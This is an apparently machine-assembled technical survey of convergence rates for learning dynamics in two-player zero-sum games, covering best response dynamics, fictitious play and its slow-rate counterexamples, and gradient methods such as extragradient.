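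The game does not have to be zero-sum, however. In any game, the sum of the regrets is the maximum over w of Ψ(z_1, w) + ... + Ψ(z_T, w), because each w_i appears in only one player's terms. If Ψ(z, w) is convex in z for every w, then Ψ at the average profile is at most the average of these values, and taking the maximum over w gives V(z̄) ≤ (sum of regrets)/T. *Variance Reduction for Matrix Games* (2019) uses this convexity to prove a similar bound for convex-concave games. Ψ is also convex in z for the two firms from earlier, because the terms w_i(12 − w_i − z_j) are linear in z and the negative of the firms' total profit, (q_1 + q_2)² − 12(q_1 + q_2), is convex. If both firms' average regret tends to zero, their average quantities approach 4 units each.

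With three or more players, a zero-sum game need not satisfy this condition. If a third person joins the café game, makes no choices, and pays the friends' winnings, the payoffs sum to zero, but the friends' incentives and the gap of 0.5 stay the same.

### The strategies behind the average

The inequality bounds only the gap of the average strategies. The strategies being played may keep cycling, as in the game U(x, y) = xy.

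The current strategies can even move away from equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras study gradient descent with a fixed step size in zero-sum games with two actions per player, where the only equilibrium mixes both actions. Unless the players start at equilibrium, at least one of them plays a pure strategy in every round from some round on. Their regret still grows only like √T, so the averages converge to the equilibrium. In matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't, the gap of the current strategies is at least 1 from that round on, while the gap of the averages tends to 0.

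Even if each player sees only the payoff of the action they played, the averages can still converge at a rate of 1/√T, while the current strategies cannot be guaranteed to converge faster than T^(−1/4) (*The Harder Path*, 2026).

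## The gap as a Lyapunov function for best response dynamics

Regret bounds limit the gap of the players' average strategies, but their current strategies may keep cycling. Hofbauer and Sorin prove that under the best response dynamics in convex-concave games, the gap of the current strategies falls at least as fast as e^(−t). They do this by differentiating the gap along the players' path. The gap is therefore a Lyapunov function, a non-negative quantity that decreases along a dynamic.

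### Moving towards a set of best responses

Recall the rule of the best response dynamics:

dx/dt ∈ BR₁(y) − x, dy/dt ∈ BR₂(x) − y.

A rule that gives a set of permitted velocities is a differential inclusion. Turning it into an ordinary differential equation would require a tie-breaking rule, and then there may be no solution. In the game U(x, y) = xy on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], suppose the maximiser always moves towards 1 when y = 0. Starting from the equilibrium (0, 0), x would have to rise. But a positive x makes y fall below 0, which makes x fall again, so no path from (0, 0) obeys the rule. Under the inclusion, both players may choose 0 as a best response at (0, 0), so staying there is a solution.

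A solution is a path that has a permitted velocity at almost every moment, so it may have corners where a best response switches. A general theorem on differential inclusions guarantees that a solution exists from every starting point. The theorem applies because each set of best responses is non-empty, closed and convex, and because when strategy profiles converge, any limit of best responses to those profiles is a best response to the limit profile. Several solutions may start from the same point, and the result below holds for all of them.

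### The proof

Let both strategy sets be convex, closed and bounded, and let U be continuous, concave in x and convex in y. Write the two best-response values as

A(y) = max over x' of U(x', y), B(x) = min over y' of U(x, y'),

so that V(x, y) = A(y) − B(x). Let α = x + dx/dt and β = y + dy/dt be the best responses towards which the players are moving. Then A(y) = U(α, y) and B(x) = U(x, β).

1. Differentiate A(y) as if α were fixed. At any other time s, A(y(s)) is at least U(α, y(s)), because α may no longer be the best response. The difference between the two is never negative and is zero at the present moment, so its derivative there is zero. Hence dA/dt is the rate at which U(α, y) changes as y moves in the direction β − y. Economists call this the envelope theorem. In the same way, dB/dt is the rate at which U(x, β) changes as x moves in the direction α − x.
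2. Use convexity in y. A convex function lies above its tangents, so U(α, β) ≥ U(α, y) + dA/dt, which gives dA/dt ≤ U(α, β) − A(y).
3. Use concavity in x. A concave function lies below its tangents, so U(α, β) ≤ U(x, β) + dB/dt, which gives dB/dt ≥ U(α, β) − B(x).
4. Subtract. The term U(α, β) cancels, leaving dV/dt ≤ −A(y) + B(x) = −V.
5. Integrate. The derivative of e^t · V is e^t · (V + dV/dt) ≤ 0, so e^t · V never increases, and V(t) ≤ e^(−t) · V(0).

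Steps 1 and 5 need more care. In step 1, the derivatives may not exist, because U may have kinks. A convex function still has a left and a right slope at every point, and Hofbauer and Sorin use the comparison in step 1 to show that the two agree at almost every moment. Step 5 requires V to be the integral of its own derivative, which is not obvious where the path touches the boundary of a strategy set, since a convex function can be infinitely steep there. But a path that leaves the boundary cannot return to it in finite time. In a matrix game, for example, a probability that is positive at one moment shrinks at most like e^(−t), so it never reaches zero. The path therefore changes from one face of the strategy set to another only finitely many times, and between those changes V is the integral of its derivative.

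In a matrix game U is linear in each strategy, so steps 2 and 3 hold with equality and V(t) = e^(−t) · V(0). The rate does not depend on the size of the matrix or how players break ties. If both players of rock-paper-scissors start with rock, the gap starts at 2 and falls to 0.01 after ln 200 ≈ 5.3 units of time. Curvature can make the gap fall faster. For U(x, y) = y² − x² on the square, both players move straight towards 0, the gap is x² + y², and dV/dt = −2V.

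The argument doesn't use the minimax theorem, so it also proves the theorem. As in the proof from regret bounds, a gap that tends to zero forces min max U − max min U to be zero. By continuity, any limit point of the path has a gap of zero, so it is a saddle point. Brown and von Neumann had already proved the theorem for finite games in 1950, using a different differential equation.

Every solution approaches the set of saddle points. Because the starting gap is bounded, for any given distance there is a single time after which all solutions are within that distance of the set. If there are many saddle points, the theorem does not guarantee that a path converges to one of them. The payoff U(x, y) still converges to the value of the game, since both lie between B(x) and A(y) and so differ by at most V(t).

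### The game U(x, y) = xy

Here V = |x| + |y|. When neither x nor y is zero, the maximiser moves towards the sign of y and the minimiser towards minus the sign of x. Writing sgn for the sign, which is 1 or −1, we have dx/dt = sgn(y) − x and dy/dt = −sgn(x) − y, so

dV/dt = sgn(x) · dx/dt + sgn(y) · dy/dt = sgn(x)sgn(y) − |x| − sgn(x)sgn(y) − |y| = −V.

From (1/2, 1/2) the players first head in a straight line for (1, −1). When y reaches 0, the maximiser's best response switches to −1 and the path turns towards (−1, −1). It continues to spiral inwards, turning each time it crosses an axis:

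| Point | (1/2, 1/2) | (2/3, 0) | (0, −2/5) | (−2/7, 0) | (0, 2/9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1 | 2/3 | 2/5 | 2/7 | 2/9 |
| Time | 0 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The path reaches (0, 0) only in the limit, after infinitely many turns. The gap falls steadily, but the Euclidean distance to the equilibrium doesn't. On the first stretch, the distance falls from 0.71 to 0.63 at (0.6, 0.2) and then rises to 0.67 at (2/3, 0), so we can't prove convergence by showing that the distance always decreases.

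### Fictitious play in continuous time

Let P(s) and Q(s) be the two players' average strategies up to time s. In continuous-time fictitious play, each player chooses a best response to the other's average at every moment. New play changes an average more slowly the longer the history, so

dP/ds ∈ (1/s)(BR₁(Q) − P), dQ/ds ∈ (1/s)(BR₂(P) − Q).

Now change the time scale by setting s = e^t, x(t) = P(e^t) and y(t) = Q(e^t). By the chain rule dx/dt = s · dP/ds, which lies in BR₁(y) − x, and the same holds for y. The averages therefore follow the best response dynamics, but on a slower clock. Since e^(−t) = 1/s,

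V(P(s), Q(s)) ≤ V(P(1), Q(1))/s.

Reducing the gap to a hundredth of its value takes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units of time in the best response dynamics, and a hundred times as much history in fictitious play. The two differ only in how they measure time, so an exponential rate in continuous time means little until one knows how many steps a computer needs to cover one unit of time.

Brown mentioned both discrete and continuous time in his original work on fictitious play. Hofbauer and Sorin credit versions of their theorem for finite zero-sum games to Brown, a 1995 preprint by Hofbauer, and Harris's *On the Rate of Convergence of Continuous-Time Fictitious Play* (1998). Harris's proof also uses a Lyapunov function, according to *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021).

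Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, give another explanation of the 1/s rate in matrix games, based on running totals instead of averages. With X = sP and Y = sQ,

s · V(P, Q) = max_i (RY)_i − min_j (RᵀX)_j.

While the players use the best responses α and β, the largest entry of RY and the smallest entry of RᵀX both change at the rate αᵀRβ. Their difference stays constant, so the gap of the averages is proportional to 1/s.

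In discrete time, each player plays one move for a whole round, even if a different move would become better partway through. The gap of the totals can then rise but never fall. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors choose rock once and then paper twice. The gap of the totals is still 2, and paper and scissors are now equally good. If both choose paper again, the gap rises to 4, so the gap of the averages after four rounds is 1, compared with 0.5 in continuous time. The 1/s rate therefore does not carry over to fictitious play in rounds, and *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows how slowly it can converge.

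The discrete process still converges. Hofbauer and Sorin compare the rounds with solutions of the inclusion over a fixed stretch of continuous time. As the steps 1/(n + 1) shrink, the rounds follow some solution more and more closely, and every solution gets close to the saddle points within a bounded time. The comparison gives no rate because it doesn't determine how soon the approximation becomes good. If players discount the past geometrically, the steps do not shrink to zero. With a discount factor close to 1, the players end up near the saddle points but may keep moving around them.

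### A recipe for other dynamics

The proof suggests a procedure that one can try on other dynamics:

1. Write the gap in terms of the best-response values, and name the strategies that achieve them.
2. Differentiate the gap along the dynamic with these strategies held fixed, as the envelope theorem allows.
3. Insert the rule by which the players move, and use the shape of the payoffs to look for a bound dV/dt ≤ −cV or dV/dt ≤ −cV^(1+p), with c and p positive.
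4. Integrate. The first bound gives V(t) ≤ e^(−ct) · V(0), and the second gives V(t) ≤ (V(0)^(−p) + pct)^(−1/p).

The second bound applies when progress slows near the equilibrium. With p = 1 the gap falls like 1/t, and with p = 2 like 1/√t. As a one-player example, let the payoff be −x⁴ and suppose the player follows its slope, so dx/dt = −4x³. The best response is always 0, and the gap is V = x⁴. Its time derivative is 4x³ · (−4x³) = −16x⁶ = −16V^(3/2), so p = 1/2 and the gap falls like 1/t².

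Step 1 is simplest in two-player zero-sum games, where the current payoffs cancel and only the best-response values remain. With more players, this cancellation alone does not guarantee convergence. Ewerhart and Valkanova (2016), in *Fictitious Play in Networks*, prove the 1/s rate for continuous-time fictitious play in zero-sum networks of two-player games, but also show that the process need not converge in arbitrary zero-sum games with more than two players.

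The same proof works, with more technical conditions, for players who choose probability distributions over a continuum of actions. It also works for stochastic games, in which play moves between states. *Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) uses the duality gap at each state as the "energy" of the system. *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) modifies the Lyapunov function because the players' estimates of future payoffs need not add up to zero.

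### Gradient descent-ascent

In gradient descent-ascent, each player follows the slope of their own payoff. For U(x, y) = xy, this gives the circling motion from earlier, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x. When x and y are both positive, V = x + y and dV/dt = y − x, which is positive whenever y is larger than x, so step 3 fails.

A different quantity governs the motion:

d(x² + y²)/dt = 2xy − 2yx = 0.

For r ≤ 1 the players therefore stay at their starting distance r from the origin and follow the path x = r sin t, y = r cos t, up to a shift in time. The gap rises from r to √2 · r and falls back four times in each lap. If the players start in a corner of the square, they slide along an edge until they reach the unit circle, and then follow it forever. From (1, 1), for example, y falls to 0 while x stays at 1, so the gap falls from 2 to 1. After that it swings between 1 and √2.

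The average of the strategies up to time T is at most 2r/T from the equilibrium, because the deviations from equilibrium cancel over each complete lap. *The Rate of Convergence of Continuous Fictitious Play* (Gjerstad, 1996) describes this contrast between fictitious play, which converges, and a gradient process, which does not, in games with two actions per player.

For U = xy the recipe fails because the players really don't converge. It can also fail when they do. Let

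U(x, y) = xy − x²/2 + y²/20

on the same square, with its only equilibrium at (0, 0). Under gradient descent-ascent the distance to (0, 0) always decreases, because half the derivative of its square is −x² − y²/10. When |x| ≤ 0.1, the gap is 5.5x² + 0.55y². At (0.1, 0.2) the gap is 0.077, and its derivative is 1.1 · dx/dt + 0.22 · dy/dt. Three dynamics give three different results at this point:

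| Dynamic | dx/dt | dy/dt | dV/dt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.1 | −1.2 | −0.154 |
| Gradient descent-ascent | 0.1 | −0.12 | 0.084 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 0.9 | −1.2 | 0.726 |

Gradient descent-ascent moves the players closer to the equilibrium while the gap rises, because the gap depends on the slopes of the payoff against best responses, but the players follow the slopes against each other's current strategies. The squared distance to the equilibrium is the better Lyapunov function for this game.

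### Frank-Wolfe self-play

The last dynamic in the table comes from the Frank-Wolfe method in optimisation, which replaces a function by its tangent at the current point and moves towards the point that optimises the tangent. Liu, Qin and You (2025), in *Pure Exploration via Frank-Wolfe Self-Play*, apply this method to both players of a convex-concave game at once. In a matrix game, the payoff is linear in each player's own strategy, so it equals its tangent and the method is fictitious play.

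Their application is finding the best of several options from noisy measurements. An experimenter chooses what share of the measurements each option receives. A sceptic proposes scenarios in which a different option is best, and the payoff is how much evidence the measurements provide against the sceptic's scenario. If the sceptic can mix scenarios, the game has an equilibrium. The experimenter's exact best response may spread the measurements over several options, but the tangent always has a maximum at a single option, the one with the largest partial derivative. This suits an experimenter who takes one measurement at a time.

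The gap can rise under this dynamic, as the table shows. Liu and colleagues therefore use the gradient bound on the gap,

W(z) = max over w of F(z) · (w − z),

where F(z) again lists the players' gradients. Since V ≤ W in convex-concave games, it is enough to show that W tends to zero. The proof follows the recipe, provided that U has second derivatives along the path:

1. Let w be the profile that achieves the maximum. The players move towards w, so dz/dt = w − z and W = F(z) · dz/dt.
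2. Differentiate with w held fixed. The change in z contributes −F(z) · dz/dt = −W, and the change in F contributes (dF/dt) · dz/dt.
3. In a zero-sum game, the terms that mix the two players' movements cancel in the second contribution. What remains is the curvature of U in x along dx/dt minus its curvature in y along dy/dt. The first is never positive because U is concave in x, and the second is never negative because U is convex in y.

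So dW/dt ≤ −W, and V(t) ≤ W(t) ≤ e^(−t) · W(0). At (0.1, 0.2) in the example, W is 0.234, about three times the gap. W falls at a rate of 1.19 there, while the gap rises.

In the measurement problem, the gradient can jump when some options receive no measurements, and the equilibrium may lie at such a point. In one example with three options, the optimal plan never measures the best option and divides the measurements 2:1 between the other two. A path that starts with a positive share for every option keeps all the shares positive at any finite time. For the problem of finding the best option, Liu and colleagues also show that paths from other starting points reach, within a bounded time, the region where the gradient is well behaved. They then compare the discrete rounds with the continuous paths, much as Hofbauer and Sorin do, and prove that the payoff converges to the value of the game,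 but they do not give a rate.

The proof for W doesn't require a zero-sum game. Sorin (2022), in *Continuous Time Learning Algorithms in Optimization and Game Theory*, gives it for any number of players, provided that (F(z) − F(z')) · (z − z') ≤ 0 for all profiles z and z'. With a single player, the proof reduces to the standard analysis of the Frank-Wolfe method, in which the distance from the best possible payoff also falls like e^(−t).

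In these proofs, the Lyapunov function is a maximum, and the players move towards the strategies that achieve it. Sorin applies the same idea to players who move towards P(z + F(z)), the nearest allowed profile to z + F(z). This is the profile w that maximises F(z) · (w − z) − ½‖w − z‖². The maximum never increases along the dynamic, but it need not tend to zero. For U(x, y) = xy and |x| + |y| ≤ 1, the point z + F(z) is inside the square, so dz/dt = F(z), which is gradient descent-ascent. The maximum is then (x² + y²)/2, which stays constant as the players circle the origin.

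## Convergence rates of fictitious play

In continuous-time fictitious play, the gap of the players' average strategies shrinks at rate 1/t. In discrete time, the averages still converge in every two-player zero-sum matrix game, but the rate depends on the game.

Let X list how often the row player has used each row so far, and let Y do the same for the column player. In the next round, the row player chooses the row with the largest entry of RY, which lists what each row would have earned in total against the column player's past moves. The column player chooses the column with the smallest entry of RᵀX. In the first round there is no past, so the players may choose anything. After t rounds, the gap of the totals,

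G = max_i (RY)_i − min_j (RᵀX)_j,

equals t times the gap of the average strategies. The averages therefore converge at a rate that depends on how slowly G grows.

### The error in each round

In continuous time G stays constant. In discrete time, suppose the players choose row i and column j in some round.

1. The score of row i, meaning its entry in RY, changes by R_ij. Row i had the highest score, so the new maximum is at least the old maximum plus R_ij.
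2. The score of column j also changes by R_ij. Column j had the lowest score, so the new minimum is at most the old minimum plus R_ij.
3. Subtracting the two shows that G cannot fall. It stays the same if i and j are still best responses after the round, and otherwise it rises.

G is convex because it is the largest of finitely many linear functions of X and Y. The sets on which G is constant have flat sides that meet in corners. A continuous path turns at a corner as soon as another strategy becomes equally good. Players who move in whole rounds overshoot the corner, and because G is convex, they land where G is higher. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) describes the rounds as straight steps along the continuous path.

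Each overshoot raises G by at most twice the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs. But if the players overshot in every round, G could grow in proportion to t, and the gap of the averages would not shrink. A rate requires a bound on how often the players switch strategies, which neither the continuous-time proof nor Hofbauer and Sorin's comparison of the rounds with continuous time provides.

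### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The game is symmetric, so they always make the same move and face the same scores, and G is twice the highest score. The players repeat each move for a while before switching to the next:

| Rounds so far | Latest run | Score of rock | Score of paper | Score of scissors | Gap of averages |
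|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock, 1 time | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | paper, 3 times | −3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | scissors, 5 times | 2 | −4 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 16 | rock, 7 times | 2 | 3 | −5 | 0.38 |
| 25 | paper, 9 times | −7 | 3 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 36 | scissors, 11 times | 4 | −8 | 4 | 0.22 |

The pattern continues forever. Wang (2025) reports in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* that after t = 9k² rounds, rock and scissors both have a score of 2k and paper has −4k. The gap of the averages is then 2 · 2k/(9k²) = 4/(9k) = 4/(3√t). After 900 rounds it is 0.044, and the players have chosen rock 280 times, paper 300 times and scissors 320 times.

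The square root comes from the length of the runs. At t = 9k² the players switch to rock, and each round of rock raises paper's score by 1. That score has to rise from −4k to above 2k before they switch again, which takes 6k + 1 rounds. Runs therefore get longer in proportion to the highest score, while each switch raises that score by at most 1. After m runs, the highest score is about 2m/3, and m² rounds have passed.

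The gap depends strongly on how ties are broken. If a tie between two moves always goes to the one that beats the other, the players switch exactly at the corners, so the highest score stays at 1 and the gap is 2/t, which is 0.0022 after 900 rounds. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that a suitable fixed tie-breaking rule also keeps G bounded in larger versions of the game.

### Robinson's proof and Karlin's conjecture

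Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the gap of the averages tends to zero in every matrix game, however the players break ties. The proof is by induction on the size of the matrix. Divide the rounds into long stretches of equal length:

- If some row or column is never a best response during a stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game. By induction, G grows slowly over that stretch.
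- If every row and every column is a best response at some point during a stretch, no score can be far from the others at the end of it. G is then at most a constant times the length of the stretch, however many rounds came before.

Either way, G becomes small compared with t. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin’s Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, state the rate that the induction gives. For a game with m rows and n columns, the gap is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For rock-paper-scissors the exponent in this bound is −1/4, although the actual exponent is −1/2. For a 10-by-10 game it is −1/18, so making the bound 10 times smaller takes 10¹⁸ times as many rounds.

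In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap is of order t^(−1/2) in all games. The conjecture was plausible because no-regret algorithms achieve this rate, and for decades experiments agreed with it. Daskalakis and Pan mention that the players may need exponentially many rounds, relative to the size of the game's description, before either uses any strategy that belongs to an equilibrium. This is compatible with the conjecture because strategies outside the equilibrium can have a tiny gap, as the earlier example with three rows with payoffs δ, 0 and −1 showed.

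### The counterexample that depends on ties

Daskalakis and Pan disproved the conjecture in 2014 for players who may break ties differently each time. In their game, each of two players picks a number from 1 to n. The matcher wins 1 from the avoider if the numbers are equal, and otherwise neither wins anything. Under fictitious play, the matcher picks the number that the avoider has chosen most often, and the avoider picks the number that the matcher has chosen least often.

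With two numbers, an unfavourable choice at every tie makes G grow like √t. With three numbers, Daskalakis and Pan hide the two-number game inside the larger one:

1. Start at a moment when the matcher has chosen all three numbers equally often and the avoider has chosen 3 most often.
2. The matcher repeats 3, while the avoider uses 1 and 2 until all three of the avoider's counts are equal. This takes 3G rounds and leaves G unchanged.
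3. For the next 6G rounds, both players use only 1 and 2 and follow the slow path of the two-number game. At the end, the matcher's three counts are equal again, and G has risen by an amount of order √G.
4. Return to step 1.

Each cycle takes 9G rounds and adds about √G to G. If G grows by √G/G = 1/√G per round, up to constants, then it grows like t^(2/3), and the gap of the averages is of order t^(−1/3). Embedding the three-number game in a four-number game gives t^(−1/4), and repeating this gives t^(−1/n) for n numbers.

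The construction works only if ties keep occurring and the players break them in whichever way keeps the gap large. Daskalakis and Pan therefore distinguished Karlin's strong conjecture, which allows any tie-breaking, from a weak conjecture for players who break ties by a fixed order of priority or at random. In their preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking, the gap appeared to fall like t^(−1/2).

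### Games where the square-root rate holds

Abernethy and colleagues proved that the conjecture holds in the game of matcher and avoider if ties are broken by a fixed order of priority, even if different numbers pay different positive amounts. Play then repeats a pattern in which both players choose the same number for a while, the avoider moves to a new number, and eventually the matcher follows. Each such move raises G by at most a constant and takes time proportional to G, so G grows like √t, as in rock-paper-scissors. The constant in their bound does not depend on how many numbers there are. They also show that the rate cannot be better than t^(−1/2) when all numbers pay the same.

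Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved the same rate for a family of games that generalise rock-paper-scissors. The n ≥ 3 moves form a circle, and each move beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and ties with the rest. The stakes may differ from pair to pair. The players must start with the same strategy and break ties in the same way, but any tie-breaking rule is allowed. Once G has risen above its initial value, the players cycle through the moves in a fixed order, and the number of rounds they stay on each move grows in proportion to G. The proof also covers gradient descent-ascent for almost all starting points if the step size is a sufficiently large constant. With such large steps, the players jump between pure strategies almost as in fictitious play.

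Both proofs depend on a regular order of play, which other games need not have.

### Wang's game with three blocks

Wang disproved the weak conjecture in 2025 with a 10-by-10 game in which no ties occur after the first round. Nine of the ten moves form three blocks of three. When both players choose from the same block, they play ordinary rock-paper-scissors. When they choose from different blocks, the payoffs come from a 3-by-3 matrix B or its negative:

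| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Block 1** | rock-paper-scissors | B | −B |
| **Block 2** | −B | rock-paper-scissors | B |
| **Block 3** | B | −B | rock-paper-scissors |

All entries of B lie between −0.09 and −0.02, so while both players choose from block 1, each round slightly raises every score in block 2 and slightly lowers every score in block 3. Eventually a move in block 2 has the highest score, and play moves to block 2, later to block 3, and then back to block 1.

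In phase q (q = 1, 2, 3, …), the active block goes through ordinary rock-paper-scissors from about round 36q² to about round 144q². The phase thus takes about 108q² rounds and, by the formula above, raises the highest score by about 4q, from 4q to 8q.

If a block resumed play where it had left off, its highest score would rise more and more slowly, because the runs in rock-paper-scissors keep getting longer. Wang chooses B to avoid this. While a block is idle, play in the other two blocks changes its scores. When its turn comes again, in phase q + 3, the differences between its three scores are the same as at round 36(q + 3)² of the original game, which for large q is far earlier than round 144q². All three scores are higher than they were at that round, but by the same amount, so their order is unchanged. The players therefore repeat an earlier part of rock-paper-scissors, in which the highest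 score rises faster.

Adding up the phases gives a highest score of about 2q² after about 36q³ rounds. The gap of the averages is then about 4q²/(36q³) = 1/(9q), or 0.37 · t^(−1/3) after t rounds. After 38 million rounds the gap is about 0.0011. Making it 10 times smaller takes 1,000 times as many rounds, whereas under Karlin's conjecture it would take 100 times as many.

Wang found a suitable B by computer search. The tenth move only sets up the starting scores. Both players choose it in the first round, when everything is tied, and its payoffs include small offsets that prevent all later ties, so the slow rate doesn't depend on how the players break ties.

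### Arbitrarily slow rates

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) extend the idea to a family of symmetric games, one for every whole number k ≥ 2. The game for k has (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player, and the gap of the averages is of order t^(−1/k). As in Wang's game, there are no ties after a prescribed first move. The game for k = 2 is rock-paper-scissors with a setup move.

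Suppose we already have a game in which the highest score is of order q^(k−1) at the start of phase q, and the phase lasts for a number of rounds that is also of order q^(k−1). The total number of rounds up to that point is then of order q^k, and the gap is of order 1/q, or t^(−1/k). To build the next game, the authors keep the old payoffs and add 2k + 3 moves. Each phase of the new game has three parts:

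1. The players go through about q consecutive phases of the old game, from roughly phase q to phase 2q. The highest score rises by an amount of order q^(k−1), over a number of rounds of order q^k.
2. A single "endpoint" move becomes the best response just as this stretch ends. Its score follows that of one of the old moves, with a correction for how much of the stretch remains. The players use it once, which makes the first of the reset moves a best response.
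3. The players go through the 2k + 2 reset moves in a fixed order. The first half of these moves lowers the scores of all the old moves, and the second half raises them again. At the end, the differences between the old scores are those of phase q + 1, so the next stretch can begin there instead of at phase 2q. The highest score stays the same apart from tiny changes, while another q^k rounds or so go by.

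Over the first q phases of the new game, the highest score rises to order q^k and the number of rounds t grows to order q^(k+1). The gap is again of order 1/q, which is now of order t^(−1/(k+1)).

The hard part is choosing a single set of new payoffs that, for every q, restores the old scores during the reset and keeps the reset moves from being played before their turn. Because the scores and run lengths are polynomials in q, this reduces to finitely many equations between their coefficients.

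Wang's method of using three copies of a block would at least triple the number of moves at each step, whereas with a single copy the number of moves grows only quadratically. The paper also gives a 7-by-7 game, smaller than Wang's, with a gap of order t^(−1/3).

It follows that no fixed exponent works for all games. For example, the game with k = 101, which has 10,399 moves, rules out a general bound of order t^(−0.01), even if the constant may depend on the game, because t^(−1/101) eventually exceeds any multiple of t^(−0.01). Robinson's bound still holds because its exponent depends on the size of the game. For n moves per player, the new games have an exponent of about −1/√n, while Robinson's bound allows −1/(2n − 2). Whether convergence is as slow as Robinson's bound allows in any game without ties is an open question.

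Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, has verified the construction from rock-paper-scissors upwards. The checked statements include the absence of ties after the first round and the exact constant in front of t^(−1/k). The construction and the proofs were developed with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini.

The slow rates describe behavior after very many rounds. In the 11-move game for k = 3, with payoffs rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, the gap eventually behaves like 3.2 · 10⁻¹¹ · t^(−1/3). It exceeds the gap of ordinary rock-paper-scissors only after about 5 · 10⁶³ rounds. For k = 4, the first full phase alone takes about 10⁶⁷ rounds. The payoffs were chosen to make the proof work, with no claim that a slow rate requires such extreme numbers. Whether Karlin's rate holds for games with random payoffs remains open, though experiments still support it.

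### Averages that never settle

If a game has many equilibria, a gap that tends to zero means only that the averages approach the set of equilibria. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, shows that they may keep moving within it forever. One example is this game, where the row player receives the amount shown:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
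| **Row 1** | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

In equilibrium, the column player always chooses column 3, and the row player may choose row 1 with any probability p between 1/4 and 3/4. While the fraction of rounds in which the row player has chosen row 1 is strictly inside this range, column 3 is the column player's only best response. It adds 1/4 to the scores of both rows, so the row player keeps choosing the same row, say row 1. The fraction then rises until it passes 3/4. Column 2 becomes the best response, and after a few rounds of it the row player switches to row 2. The fraction falls back to 1/4, where the same happens in reverse. The swings do not shrink, but each crossing takes about twice as many rounds as all the earlier play combined.

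Moon proves that a player's average cannot converge to any single strategy, however the players break ties, under the following conditions:

- Neither player has a strictly dominated pure strategy, meaning one that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent does. (One can usually delete such strategies first.)
- The player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size within the set of mixed strategies. A single point is not enough, and neither is a line segment if the player has three or more pure strategies.
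- Every equilibrium strategy of this player gives positive probability to all of the player's pure strategies.
- The player's average starts outside the set of equilibrium strategies. This is automatic if the players begin without any imagined past.

If the payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium is almost always unique, so the averages converge to it. Games with round-number payoffs are more likely to meet Moon's conditions. For these games, waiting until the averages stop moving is a bad stopping rule, but stopping when the gap is small enough still works.

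### Choosing the step by the gap

In round t + 1 of fictitious play, each average moves 1/(t + 1) of the way towards a best response, regardless of the effect on the gap. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, instead choose the step size η that minimises the gap V at the next profile (1 − η)z + ηb, where z is the current profile and b is a profile of pure best responses to it. The gap is convex along the line from z to b, so a binary search finds η quickly.

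As long as b remains a profile of best responses, a step of size η multiplies the gap by exactly 1 − η, as in continuous time. But the method can get stuck. If both players of rock-paper-scissors start with rock, their best response is paper, and the best step is 2/3, which leads to (1/3, 2/3, 0) and reduces the gap from 2 to 2/3. Paper and scissors are now both best responses. If the players break the tie in favour of paper, every further step towards paper increases the gap, so the best step is 0 and they stay there. Markakis and Santorinaios therefore require a minimum step δ, which breaks the tie but slightly increases the gap.

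The gap is claimed to fall like 1/(κT) over T steps, until it reaches a floor of order √(δ/κ), where κ is a constant that depends on the game. The proof divides the lead of the best responses over the next-best strategies by the gap, and needs this ratio to stay above κ. But κ is defined as the largest value of the ratio over all profiles, not the smallest. In rock-paper-scissors the ratio can be arbitrarily close to 0, since two moves can be almost tied for best at a profile with a large gap.

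The experiments better support the 1/T rate. In random games with 50 and 500 moves per player, the gap fell roughly like n/T, where n is the number of moves, until it approached the floor. Each step takes more computation than in ordinary fictitious play, but on a 50-by-50 game the method reached a gap of 0.0001 in about 4 seconds, while the ordinary version took 195.

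## Convergence of the current strategies

Regret bounds and fictitious play give guarantees for the players' average strategies. A small change to the algorithm can determine whether the last iterate also converges. Three gradient methods illustrate this on the game U(x, y) = xy, which has gradients F(x, y) = (y, −x). P again sends each point to the nearest allowed profile.

### Three gradient methods

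In gradient descent-ascent, each player takes a step of size η along the slope of their own payoff:

z_{t+1} = P(z_t + ηF(z_t)).

Away from the boundary, (x, y) moves to (x + ηy, y − ηx). The cross terms cancel in the squared distance from the equilibrium (0, 0):

(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

So every step takes the players further from the equilibrium. In continuous time they circle it, but a step of positive length follows the tangent and ends outside the circle. A smaller η slows the drift, but it continues until the players reach the edge of the square.

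The extragradient method, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, takes a trial step to h_t and then uses the gradients found there for the real step from z_t:

h_t = P(z_t + ηF(z_t)), z_{t+1} = P(z_t + ηF(h_t)).

In the example, the gradients at the trial point are (y − ηx, −x − ηy), so the real step leads to ((1 − η²)x + ηy, (1 − η²)y − ηx). This multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴,

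which is less than 1 for every η between 0 and 1.

Extragradient needs two gradient evaluations per step. Popov's optimistic gradient method needs only one, because it reuses the gradient from the previous round for the trial step:

w_{t+1} = P(z_t + ηF(w_t)), z_{t+1} = P(z_t + ηF(w_{t+1})).

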